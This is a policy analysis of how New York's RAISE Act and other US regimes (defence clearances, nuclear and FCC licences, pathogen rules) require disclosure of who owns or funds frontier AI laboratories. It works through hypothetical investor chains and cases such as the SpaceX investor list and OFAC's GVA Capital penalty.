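The Act doesn't define "beneficially own". It refers to "persons or entities" that own a stake, and its definition of a person includes companies and partnerships. A developer could therefore argue that it complies by naming an SPV. Under the federal Corporate Transparency Act, by contrast, only an individual can be a beneficial owner.

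V's actual stake is below the line, so a larger one shows the difference better. Suppose the example lab were a large frontier developer and V owned 8% of it. New York could interpret the phrase in at least three ways:

| Meaning of "beneficially own" | V | F | L | Names in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears on the share register | 8% | None | None | V |
| Has a share of the economic value | 8% | 5.6% | 3.36% | V and F |
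| Controls the shares, if votes follow ownership | 8% | 8% | 8% | V, F and L |

If ownership means economic value, L's interest would reach 5% only when V held almost 12% of the lab (0.05 ÷ 0.42 = 11.9%). If it means control, the filing would name L as soon as V held 5%. US securities law uses a version of the control test, and New York might well follow it because companies and their lawyers already know how it works. Even then, the filing might name L but not the people who own L.

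The regulator could settle the question without a new law. Section 1428 requires developers to include in the statement any information the regulator asks for, and another section of the Act lets the regulator issue rules. It could ask developers to name the individuals behind each stake, or to provide a chart of every company between those individuals and the developer.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, opened an online filing portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register there by 1 January 2027. DIGIT is new, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported its first full-time appointment only that September.

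The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers should send their quarterly summaries of risks from internal models within 30 days of the quarter's end. The guide also tells companies to prepare a disclosure statement but gives no method for tracing owners.

### Will the public see the owners?

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details of the employees they name in their statements. Morrison Foerster describes this simply as a list of developers. But the Act's exclusion of contact details could imply that DIGIT may publish the rest of each statement, including the owners, since a list of company names alone would hardly need that exclusion.

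Someone could also request the disclosure statements under New York's public-records law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of risks from internal models from that law, but that exemption does not mention disclosure statements. The state could still withhold some information under general exceptions, such as those for personal privacy and trade secrets.

Even if DIGIT kept the owners' names confidential, it could compare them with the government's lists, provided that the filing went far enough up the ownership chain. But the Act doesn't require DIGIT to make this comparison.

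### What does a missing or false filing cost?

DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, after giving notice and holding a hearing. It can also recover any unpaid contribution to the cost of running the scheme. A year of penalties comes to $365,000, which is about 0.07% of annual sales for a developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold. In a laboratory worth $20 billion, the smallest stake that Section 1428 covers is worth $1 billion, so a year of penalties is less than 0.04% of the stake's value.

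A large developer that doesn't file a disclosure statement may face larger penalties. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts a missing disclosure statement as such a failure. This is a natural reading, since filing a document with an office also transmits it, but no court has tested it.

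EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a special AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how officials would act against developers that fail to register.

Even a $3 million fine is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic. They are still likely to file, because the Act forbids them to operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement and they would not want a public dispute with the state. A fine is a weaker incentive for a developer that wants to hide a particular backer, who could easily agree to pay it.

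The more serious weakness is that all these penalties fall on the developer. Section 1428 doesn't require V to tell the developer who F is, or F to name L. If V gave a false answer, the developer would file a false statement and could be penalized for failing to correct it, but V would face no penalty under this section. The developer could partly solve this by requiring investors to disclose their owners before they buy shares, as exporters do with some customers.

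The rule's future also depends on the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for lawsuits against the state AI laws his administration considered most burdensome. Davis Polk said it was unclear how federal policy would affect New York's Act. The ownership list is unlikely to be the main target, but it would disappear if a court or Congress overturned the whole Act.

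### Other AI laws focus on the model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act and requires much the same safety framework and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster and Davis Polk both note that it doesn't require a disclosure statement, so a Californian developer with no connection to New York need not tell either state who owns it. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so an employee who discovered that a hidden investor was endangering safety might have more protection in California.

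Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its main addition is independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety duties. An auditor who examined a developer's governance might learn who its large investors are, but a safety audit does not replace an ownership filing.

The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test, so it could cover a laboratory that had no sales but had put a model on the European market. The developer must notify the European Commission, document the model, assess its risks and report serious incidents. It must also identify itself, but it need not list its shareholders. The Commission can demand more information to check compliance,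 though it would have to explain why ownership was relevant.

### When a developer joins the stock market

A developer listed on a stock market has to tell New York less about its owners, because the state's ownership threshold for disclosure rises from 5% to 50%. A widely held company will probably have no owners to report. Federal securities law makes much of the missing information public.

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must generally report it to the SEC. An investor who might seek to influence the company has five business days to file a Schedule 13D, which must state the investor's identity and plans and the source of the money, including any loans used to buy the shares. Few other ownership rules require investors to disclose where their money came from. Passive investors can usually file a shorter form that omits the source of the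 money, as can many investors who held their shares before the listing. The company must also name its holders of more than 5% in its prospectus and in the documents it sends shareholders before annual meetings.

The SEC treats someone as a beneficial owner if they have or share the power to vote or sell the shares, directly or through other companies. If L controls F and V, all of V's 4.5% counts as L's. If L also controlled another 1% through an unrelated vehicle, it would have 5.5% and would have to file. Unlike New York's law, this rule puts the duty on the investor, the only party that can add up its own stakes. If L didn't file, though, neither vehicle's stake would look large enough to attract attention.

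L could lawfully avoid filing by investing as a limited partner that cannot vote or sell the shares, even if it supplied most of the money. A contract that pays L in cash when the share price rises usually doesn't trigger a filing requirement either, because it gives L no power over the shares. Securities law is designed to warn other investors about people who could influence or take over a company, so it doesn't require everyone who profits from the company to be identified.

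### Do registers find the real owners?

People who want to hide behind a company often start by buying one from a firm that sets up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should identify their customers. *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms do this. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

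The researchers assigned different versions of the email to firms at random. Some came from an apparently low-risk customer, while others contained hints of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers then recorded whether each firm replied and what identification it asked for.

Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of the replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more careful, and offering extra money made them less careful.

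Some firms in the experiment might have asked for documents later, since the researchers didn't go on to buy the companies. The emails are also more than a decade old, and most American firms of this kind then had no legal duty to find out who owned the companies they created. Still, the finding about tax havens suggests that V's administrator in the Cayman Islands may know more about V's investors than a Delaware firm would know about the owners of an equivalent company, but outsiders can't see the administrator's files.

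Britain's public register provides more direct evidence, because outsiders can search it for errors. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, found almost 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under two years old and more than 335,000 companies that claimed to have no beneficial owner. That claim can be true, since some companies have no owner above the 25% threshold. The entries for infants were more likely to be mistyped or false, and Companies House published them because it then had little power to question what companies filed.

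A 2023 law gave the registry that power. In November 2025 the registry also began requiring directors and people with significant control to verify their identity, with a year for existing ones to comply. This should remove invented people and obvious mistakes, but a nominee who gives his own name could still pass the check.

Foreign companies that own property in Britain must report to a separate register, created in 2022. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani, Cesar Poux, Anna Powell-Smith and colleagues, found that essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or unavailable to the public for about 70% of the properties. Trusts were a major reason, because the register kept details of the people behind them confidential. The government has since allowed people to apply for some of that information. The study suggests that even when most companies file, a register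 may reveal little about ownership chains like L's, which run through several countries and types of company.

Registers may work better as a deterrent. In 2017 Britain extended its main register to Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had often used. Global Witness found that by the end of that year, new registrations of these partnerships had fallen about 80% from their peak two years earlier. Bad publicity and other causes may have contributed, and some users probably moved to similar partnerships elsewhere. A duty to report also helps prosecutors, who can charge someone with filing false information without proving the crime the company was meant to hide.

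As with FTX, even an accurate list of owners may not show where the money came from. GAO describes a former law-firm partner who set up fake private-equity funds in the British Virgin Islands, the Fenero Funds, and told banks that the funds held the wealth of respectable families. He used them to launder about $400 million from OneCoin, an international pyramid scheme, partly through accounts in the Cayman Islands and Ireland. A register could have correctly named him as the person in control, but the banks would still have needed to trace the deposits to find the fraud.

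## How do other sensitive technologies deal with hidden owners?

A US company needs the government's approval before it can work on classified defence contracts, run a nuclear reactor or operate many kinds of telecommunications network. Officials can question it about its owners and withhold approval until they get answers. An AI laboratory can usually train and sell its models without such approval. But the existing approval systems focus on foreigners who could control a company, and small investors can stay hidden even in a company that does classified work.

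### The SpaceX investor list

SpaceX builds spy satellites for the Pentagon, and while it was a private company the public knew few of its investors' names. In June 2026, a week after SpaceX's stock-market listing, ProPublica published details from the investor list of Tomales Bay Capital, the firm that had cancelled Leo Group's investment in 2021. Tomales Bay bought SpaceX shares, put them into funds and charged investors for stakes in those funds. The list was in sealed records from a Delaware lawsuit, which ProPublica had asked the court to release. Tomales Bay appealed, and the state's supreme court ruled in ProPublica's favour.

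At least a dozen of the hundreds of investors had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. They invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021. The ones ProPublica identified appeared to be rich businesspeople or their children. Even $40 million would have bought only about 0.12% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion.

One of the companies on the list belongs to David Su, a co-founder of the Beijing venture-capital firm MPCi, which has backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. Su's company put $15 million into a SpaceX fund in 2020. The US government has sanctioned two satellite companies in MPCi's portfolio for allegedly helping the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. MPCi said that Su is a Singaporean citizen who lives in Singapore and that he did not receive non-public information about SpaceX. ProPublica reported no evidence that he did anything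 improper.

Other investors on the list are shell companies whose owners ProPublica could not identify, even with the middleman's own records. HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company, invested roughly $10 million in 2020. Venture capitalist Roman Sobachevskiy signed its incorporation papers but did not answer ProPublica's questions, including one about whose money it was. AM FIG Cayman Limited, which gave an address in Qatar, invested a similar amount.

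A lawyer for Tomales Bay said its investors were passive limited partners who received financial reports on the funds and no other information about SpaceX. He added that most, if not all, of the investors on the list were not citizens of China, Russia or any other foreign adversary, and that some only had mailing addresses there. But according to the minutes of a 2021 meeting, the firm's head, Iqbaljit Kahlon, promised a potential investor in China quarterly business updates, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its chief financial officer. He may not have delivered everything he promised. No public evidence shows that SpaceX's technology reached any of these investors, and US law does not ban Chinese investment in defence contractors.

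### A sanctioned Russian behind a venture-capital firm

In another case, the government identified the hidden investor as the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. GVA Capital, a San Francisco firm that invests in AI and robotics, among other fields, managed an investment for him after the United States had sanctioned him. OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces US sanctions, fined the firm $215,988,868 (OFAC, 2025).

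In 2016 GVA's managers visited Kerimov at his estate in France and showed him prototypes from an American company that OFAC does not name. He agreed to invest $20 million. The money came from Prosperity Investments, a partnership based in Guernsey, and went into GVA Auto, a Delaware SPV. Kerimov was not yet under US sanctions. By the time the government sanctioned him in April 2018, the chain ran:

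Kerimov → Heritage Trust (Delaware) → Definition Services (British Virgin Islands) → Prosperity Investments (Guernsey) → GVA Auto (Delaware) → the US company

GVA received a legal opinion that sanctions did not block Prosperity, because no sanctioned person owned 50% of it on paper. OFAC disagreed, because Kerimov still had an interest in Prosperity through the trust. The opinion also included a warning that no sale of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. GVA went on discussing possible sales with Kerimov's nephew, knowing that he was acting for Kerimov.

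OFAC counted four prohibited transactions or attempts, worth $107 million in total. The law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of each, which gives $214 million. OFAC added almost $2 million because GVA answered a subpoena 28 months late. GVA first handed over about 173 documents and certified that its response was complete, then produced another 1,300 after OFAC warned it of the penalty. *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the penalty notice is neither a settlement nor an admission of wrongdoing.

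Kerimov was sanctioned after he had invested, so a single check in 2016 would not have been enough. The American company's share register would presumably have shown a GVA vehicle, not his name. OFAC learned of a planned transfer of the shares only in April 2021, when the investment was worth about $436 million. Kerimov had also seen the prototypes before he invested, so prospective investors can evidently learn about a technology without owning shares. OFAC did not allege that showing him the prototypes broke the law.

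The case may be linked to the SpaceX list. ProPublica reports that Sobachevskiy co-owned a company that the Treasury fined hundreds of millions of dollars for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment. That description fits GVA. Nobody has accused Sobachevskiy himself of wrongdoing, and Tomales Bay says the oligarch had no part in the SpaceX investment.

### Defence clearances

A company needs a **facility clearance** to do classified work for the US government. It can't get one while it is under **foreign ownership, control or influence** (FOCI) unless it has put effective safeguards in place, as Corporate Compliance Insights explains. According to the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters at the company, even if it never uses that power.

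The company starts by completing a questionnaire, Standard Form 328. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines the answers for the Pentagon. Versions of the form from different years have required companies to disclose, among other things:

- foreigners who own 5% or more of any class of their shares, directly or through other companies;
- whether nominees, or other arrangements that conceal the beneficial owner, account for 10% or more of any class of voting shares;
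- debts and contracts with foreigners;
- foreigners who provide 5% or more of their income;
- managers who also work for foreign organisations.

The 5% ownership question is in the *Instructions for Completion of the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, and the nominee question is in a 2018 copy of the form from GSA, the agency that manages federal forms. Companies also had to report if foreigners together provided 30% of their income. Viasat's *FOCI Criteria*, a supplier questionnaire that appears to follow a newer version, lowers the combined threshold to 15% and counts gifts and endowments as well as revenue. The form can reveal dependence on foreign money at an organisation with no foreign shareholders. The public can't see the answers, because the U.S. government's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) classes the completed form as controlled information.

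V owns only 4.5% of the example lab, but the 5% threshold applies to "any class" of shares, and start-ups usually create a new class in each funding round. If V bought its $900 million of shares in a round that raised $3 billion, it would own 30% of that class. V would have stayed below 5% only if the round had raised more than $18 billion. If the lab applied for a clearance, it would therefore probably have to disclose V and ask who owns it. V's organiser could refuse to answer, but the lab might then lose the chance to do classified work.

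If DCSA finds foreign influence, it can still approve the company with safeguards that depend on how much power the foreigner has. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the main types:

| Safeguard | When DCSA uses it | What the foreign investor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The stake is too small to elect a director, such as a British citizen's 10% | Its shares and votes, but no access to classified information |
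| Security control agreement | The investor can appoint a director but does not control the company, such as a Danish company with 25% | Its seat on the board |
| Special security agreement | The investor controls the company | Board seats and a say in business decisions, under the supervision of independent US directors |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor controls the company | Its financial interest and a veto over a few major decisions |

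A company under a special security agreement may need a further government decision before it can see the most sensitive information, such as top-secret material. A company with a proxy agreement has no such restriction, because the foreign owner hands its voting power to three US citizens. They must have security clearances and DCSA's approval, and they can't have had any previous involvement with the owner or the company. They need the owner's consent only to sell most of the company's assets, pledge its shares as security for a loan, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust works almost the same way, but the owner also gives the trustees legal title to its shares.

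In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending ownership disclosure to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, according to the Federal Register. Contractors would have to report their beneficial owners to DCSA and keep that information current. If officials found a risk that the company could reduce, it would have to agree to do so within 90 days of receiving the contract. The Pentagon estimated that 3,774 companies a year win contracts of this size. It assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each bidder, which gives 37,740 affected companies.

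The proposal would exempt commercial products and services unless a senior official decided that a contract posed a security risk. The exemption could cover a laboratory that sold the Pentagon the same AI service it sells to banks. Comments closed on 6 July 2026.

### Nuclear licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further than disclosure and bars the government from licensing a nuclear reactor if it knows or has reason to believe that a foreigner owns, controls or dominates the applicant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) describes this ban and a recent change that relaxes it.

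The law doesn't set a percentage of ownership that counts as control, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers who can make decisions as well as who holds the shares. A company needs the NRC's consent before it transfers control of a licence, so it can't avoid the ban by selling to a foreign buyer after the reactor is running.

The ban could stop projects even when the owner came from a close ally. A planned reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland lost its American partner, leaving the French company EDF as the only applicant, and in 2012 an NRC licensing board ruled EDF ineligible. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* argues that the NRC had turned the law into an almost complete ban on majority foreign ownership, which limited investment. The institute campaigns for looser rules, but Congress took a similar view when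 it passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024.

The NRC's new rule took effect on 7 July 2026, as the agency confirmed in the Federal Register. It lifts the ban for investors from India and 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Turkey is an OECD member but does not qualify, because Congress excluded countries with government bodies that were under certain US sanctions in July 2024, and Turkey's defence-procurement agency was under such sanctions. Before granting a licence, the NRC must still determine that it would not harm national security or public safety.

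The exception covers any company incorporated in one of the 37 countries, even if its owners live elsewhere. If L set up a company in Luxembourg to buy a reactor, that company might appear to qualify. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the NRC has not settled how it will treat ownership structures that include investors from other countries. The NRC could still refuse L on security grounds, but it would first have to identify L as the owner. The ultimate owner's identity mattered less under the old ban, because the NRC could reject the Luxembourg company simply for being foreign.

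The ban still applies to plants that reprocess spent fuel and reactors that produce plutonium, which could supply material for weapons.

### Telecommunications licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long limited foreign ownership of companies that use the radio spectrum. Foreigners need the FCC's approval to directly own more than 20% of a broadcaster or certain other licensees, or more than 25% of the US company that controls one, according to JD Supra's *FCC’s January Actions Intensify National Security and Foreign Ownership Oversight*. Many licensees must also file ownership reports. A mobile-phone company, for example, generally has to name everyone with a direct or indirect interest of 10% or more.

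In January 2026 the FCC added rules aimed at **foreign adversaries**, which the Commerce Department lists as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. According to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026), holders of the most sensitive licences must state whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them. Holders of less sensitive licences have to file only if one does, and some licensees are exempt from the initial filing. The rules also cover satellite operators and companies that land undersea cables, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Adopts New Foreign Adversary Attestation and Disclosure Rules*.

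A company must answer yes if someone from a foreign-adversary country holds at least 10% of its votes or equity. It can then try to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that the investor has no real power over it. An investor who lives outside such a country can still count as a foreign adversary if he is acting on the orders of an organisation that an adversary government mostly finances. The definition therefore covers some investors who use their own names but act for someone else.

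A company that answers yes must name everyone with a direct or indirect stake of 5% or more, draw a diagram of the ownership chain, and report later changes within 30 days. The FCC wants the public to have access to this information. If a company misses the deadline or files false information, the FCC can fine it or begin proceedings to revoke its licence. The threat is credible because the FCC has already revoked the authorisations of several Chinese carriers, according to Latham & Watkins' *FCC Expands Oversight of Licensees and Other Regulated Entities*.

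Only companies that answer yes have to produce the diagram, so if a company doesn't know about a Chinese investor and honestly answers no, the FCC won't see the ownership chain that might have revealed the investor. Suppose the example lab held a sensitive FCC licence, L was Chinese and V owned 12% of the lab. If L controlled F and V, the lab would have to answer yes. If L were only a limited partner without votes, it would have an economic interest of 5.04% (0.60 × 0.70 × 12%), and the lab could answer no. With V's actual stake of 4.5%, the lab could answer no in either case.

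As of June 2026, the FCC had not begun collecting these answers because it was waiting for the White House budget office to approve the filing requirement.

### The laboratory in Reedley

Biology has strict controls on some pathogens, but no rule requires every private laboratory to identify its backers. The Washington Free Beacon reported that local officers found an unlicensed laboratory in an old warehouse in Reedley, California, in December 2022. Workers there were handling thousands of vials of biological material. KVPR (2023) reported that several agencies investigated the presence of infectious agents, including those that cause COVID-19, malaria and hepatitis.

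The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, used the name David He, according to KFSN's *U.S. Representatives unveil illegal Reedley lab investigation report* (2023). Newsweek (2023) reported that he worked through several companies, including Prestige Biotech. Federal agents arrested him in October 2023 on suspicion of making and distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to federal officials. These charges did not concern biological weapons.

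The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which subpoenaed records from the city, described Zhu as a Chinese citizen with links to the Chinese government and a fugitive from Canada, where a court had ordered him to pay about C$330 million over stolen American technology. The committee also found that the operation had received millions of dollars in unexplained payments from Chinese banks. This is the most important finding about its funding, but it doesn't show who sent the money or why. A payment through a Chinese bank could come from a customer, a relative or a government agency. The committee exists to investigate the Chinese government, so it had reason to stress the last possibility.

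The committee also criticised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency. CDC investigators had missed a freezer labelled "Ebola", and when the city told the agency about it, the CDC said the contents did not need testing. The city then destroyed the material, so nobody knows what was in the freezer.

Much US oversight of risky biology is a condition of federal research funding. Institutions that receive grants for genetic engineering from the National Institutes of Health must follow its safety guidelines and have a committee review such work. Zhu's companies had no known federal grants, so these conditions did not apply to them. Private laboratories can adopt the guidelines voluntarily, but one that wants to avoid attention has little reason to.

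Private laboratories still have to obey other laws. Anyone who possesses a pathogen on a federal list, such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, must register with the government, regardless of who pays for the work. The government then vets the people in charge, including anyone who owns at least half of the organisation. But HIV and the malaria parasite are not on the list. The laboratory in Reedley also had to comply with building codes and rules on medical tests, which allowed local officials to act. None of these rules would have required Zhu to explain the payments in advance.

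In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a strategy for experiments that receive no federal funding and could make pathogens more dangerous. Nobody has shown that Zhu's laboratory ran experiments that could do this.

### How the rules compare

| Regime | What triggers disclosure? | At what percentage? | Who receives the information? | What can the government do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
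| Defence clearance | Applying for or holding a clearance | 5% of any class of shares, with separate questions about debts and income | DCSA | Refuse or withdraw the clearance |
| Nuclear reactor licence | Applying for, renewing or transferring a licence | No fixed percentage, because control matters | The NRC | Refuse the licence |
| FCC foreign-adversary rules | Holding or applying for a covered licence | 10% generally requires a yes, and the company must then name holders of 5% | The FCC and probably the public | Fine the company or revoke its licence |
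| Listed pathogens | Possessing a listed pathogen | 50%, or a management role | The federal agencies that run the register | Refuse registration or prosecute |
| Other privately funded biology | No general trigger | None | Nobody | Use other laws, as prosecutors did in the Reedley case |

### What carries over to AI

The US government could put the defence form's questions to AI laboratories more easily than it could make them answer. Contractors answer to get a clearance, and phone companies answer to keep their licences. A frontier laboratory often needs neither, so it loses nothing by not asking V who its investors are. Laboratories that do classified work already face the defence rules, and the Pentagon's proposal could extend them to some that sell it unclassified services. The rules would still not cover a secretive laboratory with no product and no government customer.

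The questions suit AI well because they cover debts, contracts, gifts and income, which can all give influence to someone who owns no shares. A similar form could reveal a foreign lender, or a backer that was also a laboratory's largest customer. Counting each class of shares separately would also help, because V could easily own less than 5% of a laboratory but a large part of the shares issued in its latest funding round.

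A threshold based on the whole company would miss much more. The largest stake among the dozen or so SpaceX investors with Chinese, Hong Kong or Russian addresses was worth $40 million, a small fraction of 1% of the company. Missing such stakes may not matter if the purpose is to prevent foreign control, because nobody can run a company with so small a stake, but it matters more if the purpose is to keep a listed organisation's money out of the lab or to notice that an investor has asked to see its research.

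Defence safeguards limit that access without banning the investment. The example lab could do the same by giving V only financial information. But for defence contractors, the government decides which information is classified and checks how companies protect it. Most AI laboratories decide for themselves which methods are sensitive, and no outside inspector checks whether they make exceptions for an investor whose money they need.

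The nuclear ban is the least suitable model. Congress relaxed it because reactors needed foreign capital, and AI laboratories depend on outside investors even more. A reactor also stays in one place for decades and rarely changes hands, while a start-up laboratory may sell shares several times in two years. A review that suits a reactor could delay a funding round until the laboratory ran out of cash.

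For now, many AI laboratories are closer to privately funded biology, where the authorities have no general right to ask who is paying. The comparison overstates the risk in one respect, because a frontier AI laboratory is much harder to hide than the one Zhu could run in a warehouse with freezers and ordinary equipment. Its chip suppliers and power company know it exists, though they are unlikely to know who has invested in it.

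## Which further measures are proposed, and what would they cost?

Most published proposals for regulating AI developers would make them report on safety but not on who owns them. One proposal would apply the reporting rules for publicly listed companies to large private ones. The other options below either adapt existing rules, such as New York's ownership filing, or are steps laboratories could take without a new law.

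| Measure | Where it comes from | Failure it addresses | Who checks the answer | Would it reveal L? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover labs by spending, computing power or capability | Published proposals | Labs without revenue don't have to file | The regulator | No, it only decides which labs must file |
| A 1% threshold with a control test | Option based on existing rules | V's 4.5% stake is too small to report | The lab, then the regulator | Yes, if V and F answer truthfully |
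| A confidential register | Option based on existing rules | Officials can't compare owners with their lists | The agency that runs it | Only to officials, and only if filings go as far as L |
| Public reporting by large private companies | Published proposal | Companies can raise billions and stay private | Auditors and the SEC | Probably not |
| Source-of-funds checks on large gifts | Option based on existing rules | A named donor may be giving someone else's money | The recipient | Not as an investor, but perhaps as a donor |
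| Transfer restrictions | Already used by Anthropic and OpenAI | Shares change hands without the lab's knowledge | The lab | No, though a ban on SPVs would keep V out |
| Ownership certificates | Option for laboratories | The lab knows only V | Each manager in the chain, then the lab | Yes, if F's manager answers truthfully |
| Limits on technical information | Option for laboratories | Controlled technology could reach L | The lab | No |
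| Refusing untraceable money | Option for laboratories | Investors can hide their owners and still buy shares | The lab | No, but L couldn't invest through V |

### Which laboratories should have to file?

New York's ownership rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it misses the example lab and most neolabs. A test based on spending would cover more of them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending would cover a well-funded laboratory in its first year. They don't propose ownership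 disclosure, but a legislature could add it.

They argue that a computing threshold is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Yet SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, would almost certainly not have covered it, because the bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such models also perform better when given more time to work on a question, which a count of training operations does not measure. Caputo (2025) similarly warned that rules based on pretraining, the first stage of training, would become less effective as developers relied more on other methods.

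Regulators would also have to decide which operations to count, such as whether to include those used in failed training runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated and discarded work would let developers hide much of a model's development from oversight.

A law could instead cover any laboratory whose models show dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities. The government's classified hacking test under Executive Order 14409 could reduce this problem, but only if laboratories submit their models.

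An imprecise threshold does less harm in an ownership rule than in a safety rule, because a filing costs a laboratory relatively little. A computing threshold would also cover laboratories that spend far less than $1 billion. If H100 chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, as in the earlier calculation, 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A law that applied above either the computing or the spending threshold would miss the fewest developers.

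A hidden owner could split research among several companies to keep each one's spending below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat some related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. This reply is weaker when the owner is hidden, because officials can't add up the companies' spending until they know who controls them.

Anthropic has proposed a test that would cover developers with high revenue or high spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Most bills in Congress still apply only to developers that have revenue or offer a model. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 sets thresholds for both revenue and spending, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would apply to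 nonprofits as well as companies, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but it covers information about models, not about who owns their developers.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, could weaken ownership disclosure. It would override state laws that specifically target AI model development for three years, which could suspend New York's ownership list. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan includes no federal replacement.

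Suppose the example lab spends $1.2 billion on research this year and has trained, but not released, a model above 10^26 operations:

| Law or proposal | Main test | Does it cover the example lab? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than $500 million in revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in specified spending | No |
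| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Offering a model that poses significant risks, has over 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10^26 operations to train | Not until it offers the model |
| Anthropic's proposal | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion in AI research spending | Yes |

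### A lower threshold and a control test

Even if New York's rule covered the example lab, V's 4.5% stake would fall below its 5% threshold. The state could lower the threshold to 1% and require developers to trace each stake by both economic value and control. Existing ownership rules use both measures.

The value test would identify L because its economic interest is 1.89%, even if it is a limited partner without votes. If L controls F and V, the control test would attribute the whole 4.5% to it. At a 2% threshold, L would have to be named only if it controlled F and V.

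The 1% threshold would keep the task manageable, since at most 100 shareholders can each own 1% of a company. But it would still leave large stakes in the biggest developers undisclosed. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.3 trillion, 1% is worth $13 billion, so the law might also require disclosure of any stake worth more than $1 billion.

L could still avoid a 1% value test by splitting its money between two unrelated vehicles, each giving it an interest of about 0.95%. Only L could add up the two interests, so the law would have to require investors to report their combined interests, as securities law does for large holders of public companies.

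Fines may not work against an investor abroad. British law allows a stronger penalty: a company can freeze the shares of someone who ignores its questions about ownership. The holder then can't sell the shares, vote or collect dividends. If the example lab could do this to V, L couldn't cash in its $378 million. Neither could the investors who supplied the other $522 million. They may have done nothing wrong, but they would have a good reason to press F's manager for an answer.

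### Who should see the names?

A public register would let outsiders look for owners that officials had missed, but it could expose investors to harassment or robbery. A confidential register would avoid most of this harm and still let officials check the owners against the Entity List and other records.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would exempt safety assessment reports from federal public-records law, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills. A similar exemption could cover ownership filings.

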